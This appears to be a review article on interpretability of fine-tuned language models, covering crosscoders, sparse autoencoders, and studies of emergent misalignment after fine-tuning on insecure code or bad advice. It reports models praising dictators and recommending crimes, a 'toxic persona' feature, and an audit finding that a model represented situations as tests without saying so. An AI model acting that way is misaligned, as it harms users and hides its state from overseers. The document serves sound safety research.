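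Because the formulas contain parentheses, the results can be compared indirectly with those of the parentheses study. Models trained on more code did not generally balance parentheses better. They were more accurate because they put the right words in the right roles. These models are much smaller than Code Llama, but the result is a reason not to assume that more code alone produces better mechanisms for matching parentheses.

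Researchers disagree about whether training on code improves reasoning. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that it consistently does. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a 10-trillion-token corpus with and without standalone programs, and found the opposite for difficult mathematics. The model trained with the programs was much better at programming but scored 14% lower on mathematics on average. Its score was 23% lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, but hardly different on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems.

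The total amount of training was the same, so removing code meant training on more of everything else, including mathematics. The result combines the effect of code with the effect of the data it displaced. Code Llama is closer to Petty and colleagues' second series, because its code training was added to Llama 2's pretraining.

Zhao and colleagues think earlier studies found a benefit partly because they counted web markup and mixtures of code and explanation as code. Their training data included such mixtures in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't test this directly. A separate experiment gives some support. They trained a classifier to recognise code, used it to select mathematical texts with a similar structure, and replaced other mathematical texts with them. Mathematics scores rose by 18% on average, and programming scores fell by about 1%. The selected texts were about five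 times as long as those in the original MATH data, so their length may have contributed to the higher mathematics scores.

This study used mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Removing code from the training data considerably changed which experts handled code and also changed some of the routing for mathematics. Removing only the code-like mathematical texts had a smaller effect.

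In models trained from scratch, experts are numbered as arbitrarily as attention heads. The smaller change after removing the mathematical texts suggests that numbering alone doesn't explain the results. But a second model trained on the full data from a different seed would show how much routing varies when the data stay the same.

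## Can what is learned about a base model be used on its fine-tuned versions?

The second guess from the tiny-model experiment was that needless specialised circuits could make interpretability much harder. The problem would be worst with fine-tuning, because developers make many versions of each base model, and researchers would have to start again on each version if it had its own circuits. In practice, much of what researchers learn about a base model seems to carry over, at least after light fine-tuning. But their tools for comparing two models have sometimes shown differences that don't exist.

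### Reusing a base model's features

Most of this work compares features instead of whole circuits. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j$ is how active that feature is. On any one token, $f_j$ is zero for nearly all features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Training and labelling a dictionary takes a lot of work, so using one dictionary for both a base model and its fine-tuned versions would save effort.

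*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the base version of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, on the chat version, because the researchers had no SAEs for the chat version. When they replaced each model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the loss on web text rose by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. The SAE therefore worked almost as well on the chat model, though it lost a good deal of information in both. A chat model is also likely to differ least from its base on web text, so the test doesn't show how well the SAE describes conversations.

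A base model's SAE is also limited to describing the fine-tuned model with features from its own dictionary. If fine-tuning adds a feature, the SAE will miss it or split it among old ones. This could explain why the earlier study of Gemma 3 1B found large changes in features but hardly any in raw activations.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids this blind spot by learning a single dictionary from both models at once. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated their comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each token, a crosscoder computes one set of feature activations $f_j$ and uses it to reconstruct both models:

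$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature therefore has two directions, one per model. If only the chat model uses a feature, its base direction should shrink to zero. Lindsey and colleagues compared the lengths of the two directions with the score

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

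A score of 1 means that only the chat model uses the feature, 0 means that only the base model does, and 0.5 means that the two models' directions for the feature are equally long. If the base direction is half as long as the chat direction, the score is 0.75.

In Gemma, 3,176 features scored above 0.9, as if chat training had created thousands of new concepts. Minder and colleagues showed that most of them were not specific to the chat model. The cause was the penalty that the original crosscoder uses to keep the number of active features small. For each feature, the penalty is

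$$f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

This penalty can produce two kinds of error. The first, called complete shrinkage, can occur when a concept is present in the base model but weak. The penalty for keeping the concept's base direction may then outweigh the gain in accuracy, in which case training shrinks the direction to zero and the concept wrongly looks new.

The other error, latent decoupling, happens because the penalty doesn't favour shared features. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in both models. The penalty is $f_j(1+1) = 2f_j$ for a single shared feature, and also $2f_j$ in total for two separate features, one for each model. The crosscoder can therefore store the same concept twice, which makes one copy look unique to the chat model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly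 the same direction.

To detect these errors, they measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. They then trained a crosscoder without that penalty, keeping only a fixed number of the most active features in each batch of text. Storing a concept as two features now counts twice toward that limit, so training favors a single feature shared by both models. Most of the chat-only features this crosscoder found were genuinely specific to the chat model.

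Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and compared the resulting predictions with the intact chat model's. At the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the top-ranked features closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the other half closed 6%. All the features together closed 78% of the gap at the start but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the crosscoder's features did.

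The chat-only features include ones for harmful requests, questions about the model's own feelings, and false statements by the user. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the tokens that mark whose turn it is in a conversation. This fits Gupta and colleagues' earlier finding that the chat format alone could make a base model more responsive to misleading hints.

Even the improved crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different text. This seriously limits its use for determining whether fine-tuning builds new circuits, because thousands of chat-only features could represent new concepts or old concepts that the chat model uses in new situations.

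### Fine-tuning on insecure code

A small amount of training on code can change a model's behaviour far beyond code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then praised dictators, recommended crimes and gave other harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

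How often this happened depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original study's rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open code model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

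The educational version shows that the flawed code alone does not cause the change. The model apparently also learns something about the kind of assistant that would provide such code without a warning, so a circuit for writing security flaws would not explain why the model praises dictators.

### A persona from pretraining

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair. To find the relevant features, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning.

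1. They ran the models on 44 questions and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning.
2. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o and checked whether its answers became misaligned, meaning malicious, illegal or unethical.
3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect and read the texts that activated them.

The strongest of the ten features, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm or satire.

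The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so fine-tuning can reduce the loss by making that character more active, which also brings out the character's other habits.

The search could find only features already in the SAE's dictionary, so it can't rule out that fine-tuning also created new ones. The steering result is stronger evidence. Adding a single vector made the original model misaligned, so the model must already have had whatever turns that vector into misaligned answers. But the account fits fine-tuning on bad advice better than fine-tuning on insecure code, which caused less misalignment and activated a different mixture of the ten features.

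The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After another 35 training steps on 120 examples of secure code, GPT-4o's misaligned answers had almost disappeared. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned. This resembles the quick recoveries in the earlier experiments on counting and story writing.

### How small can the change be?

Concurrent work by Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with much smaller changes. As Miles Wang and colleagues summarise it, the models had as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and the smallest change was a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter replaces the matrix $W$ with $W + ba^T$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. For an input $x$, the output becomes

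$$Wx + (a^T x)\,b$$

The adapter can only add the fixed vector $b$, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. It cannot implement a new multi-step procedure, so the rest of the model must already be able to produce the misaligned answers.

Nadaf looked for such a mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for four subject areas, including code, and reduced the differences in each area to four directions. The four sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets.

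Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it's less surprising that the misalignment didn't spread to other subjects. The results come from one model that had already been instruction-tuned, so the directions may not date from pretraining.

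Nadaf also fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on the educational version. The insecure-code runs gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the educational runs gave 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of what happened in GPT-4o. Explanations based on models of this size may therefore not fully apply to the original result.

### The heads involved

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they found a direction in layer 23 that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. They ranked 368 heads by how far each head's output from the fine-tuned version moved the original model along that direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions.

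The table shows the share of misaligned answers when they replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with the original model's.

| Version | All heads fine-tuned | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads also had similar effects when the researchers moved their outputs between versions. On average, the transferred outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the target version's own outputs had on its preference for misaligned answers.

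This is good evidence that the same heads matter in all three versions, though the test used only nine questions. It doesn't show that fine-tuning changed those heads, because each replacement output came from a run of the original model and so also removed the effect of changes in earlier layers. All three versions were fine-tuned on bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same heads matter after fine-tuning on insecure code.

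### New algorithm or changed setting?

These studies suggest that fine-tuning on bad data mostly adjusts a mechanism the model already has. The feature is active on pretraining text, one added vector is enough to produce the behaviour, and about a hundred good examples can reverse it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each MLP neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base, and also reports that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining.

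The evidence covers directions, heads and neurons but leaves out most of the steps between them. We don't know, for example, how the model gets from flawed code to the toxic persona, or how the persona changes an answer about politics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a full explanation may need work on circuits.

The base model's features were useful in practice even without a full explanation. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, GPT-4o showed mild misalignment once 75% of the examples were insecure, but the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5%. A researcher who knew the feature from earlier work could therefore have detected the problem before it appeared in the answers.

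### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change how a model processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text before and after narrow fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret this difference, they found the words it made the model predict. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations and read the text the model generated.

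For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". A model trained on false facts about baking began to write about cakes when asked for a joke.

The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent asked each model at most five questions and identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters and included six trained on bad advice, but none trained on insecure code.

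The traces probably result from overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so a model can reduce its loss by always shifting its predictions towards that subject. In a test of this explanation on three models, replacing the activations along the trace with the base model's made all three worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

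Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. Even one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data had a large effect, and with equal parts the agent mostly failed. In some cases, the model also learned the intended facts less well. Training for a somewhat broader domain left a weaker trace, and ordinary chat training left little or none.

The researchers therefore warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as typical. The warning also applies to the misalignment studies above, which used the same kind of training. Wang and colleagues say that brief, narrow fine-tuning made the relevant features easier to find, and that their SAE might not work as well after longer training. Code Llama's further training was far longer and more varied, so a base-model SAE that works on a chat version may not work on Code Llama.

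### Does circuit analysis work in large models?

Reusing a circuit from a base model requires finding it first, which becomes harder as models grow. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a general model with 70 billion parameters, chooses the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and other standard methods still worked, and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP layers involved in this choice.

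Explaining those heads was harder. Some seemed to identify an answer by its place in the list, but this explained only part of their behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. The researchers therefore located the circuit despite the model's size, but their description of it failed to generalise, as descriptions of much smaller models have.

A different approach is to train models that are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) describes models that OpenAI trained with most of their weights forced to zero, which leaves few connections to trace. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing a circuit alone severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

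This has some bearing on the second guess, because it suggests that dense models use far larger circuits than these tasks require. The extra size could come from specialised circuits, but it could also come from neurons that each have several functions.

The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights, including those of a sparse model trained on code. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models it tested.

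Companies do not release weight-sparse models as products, so these findings would be more useful if they also explained dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with an existing dense one, using linear maps they call bridges to convert activations between the two. A researcher could then study a circuit in the sparse model and test it in the dense one. If the dense model is later fine-tuned, the bridges may no longer fit it, just as a base model's SAE may not.

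### Moving away from complete explanations

Two of the largest interpretability teams no longer make complete explanations their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind said their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey said Anthropic's team had made a similar change over the previous year and now favoured research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

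Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Models have also taken harmful actions that the company needs to investigate now. And a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. The change doesn't show that specialised circuits from fine-tuning cause this difficulty, since a complete account of a base model would be difficult too.

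Some newer methods don't look for circuits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. In a separate test, the descriptions helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, even when the agents had no access to its training data. Such descriptions can reveal what a fine-tuned model represents, but they don't identify the heads or neurons that compute it.

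*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata blames the tangled neurons of early image models mainly on flaws in the models' design and on weak tools. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could compare a base model with its fine-tuned version neuron by neuron, as Shone and Dunlap did, without first training a dictionary that may not fit both.
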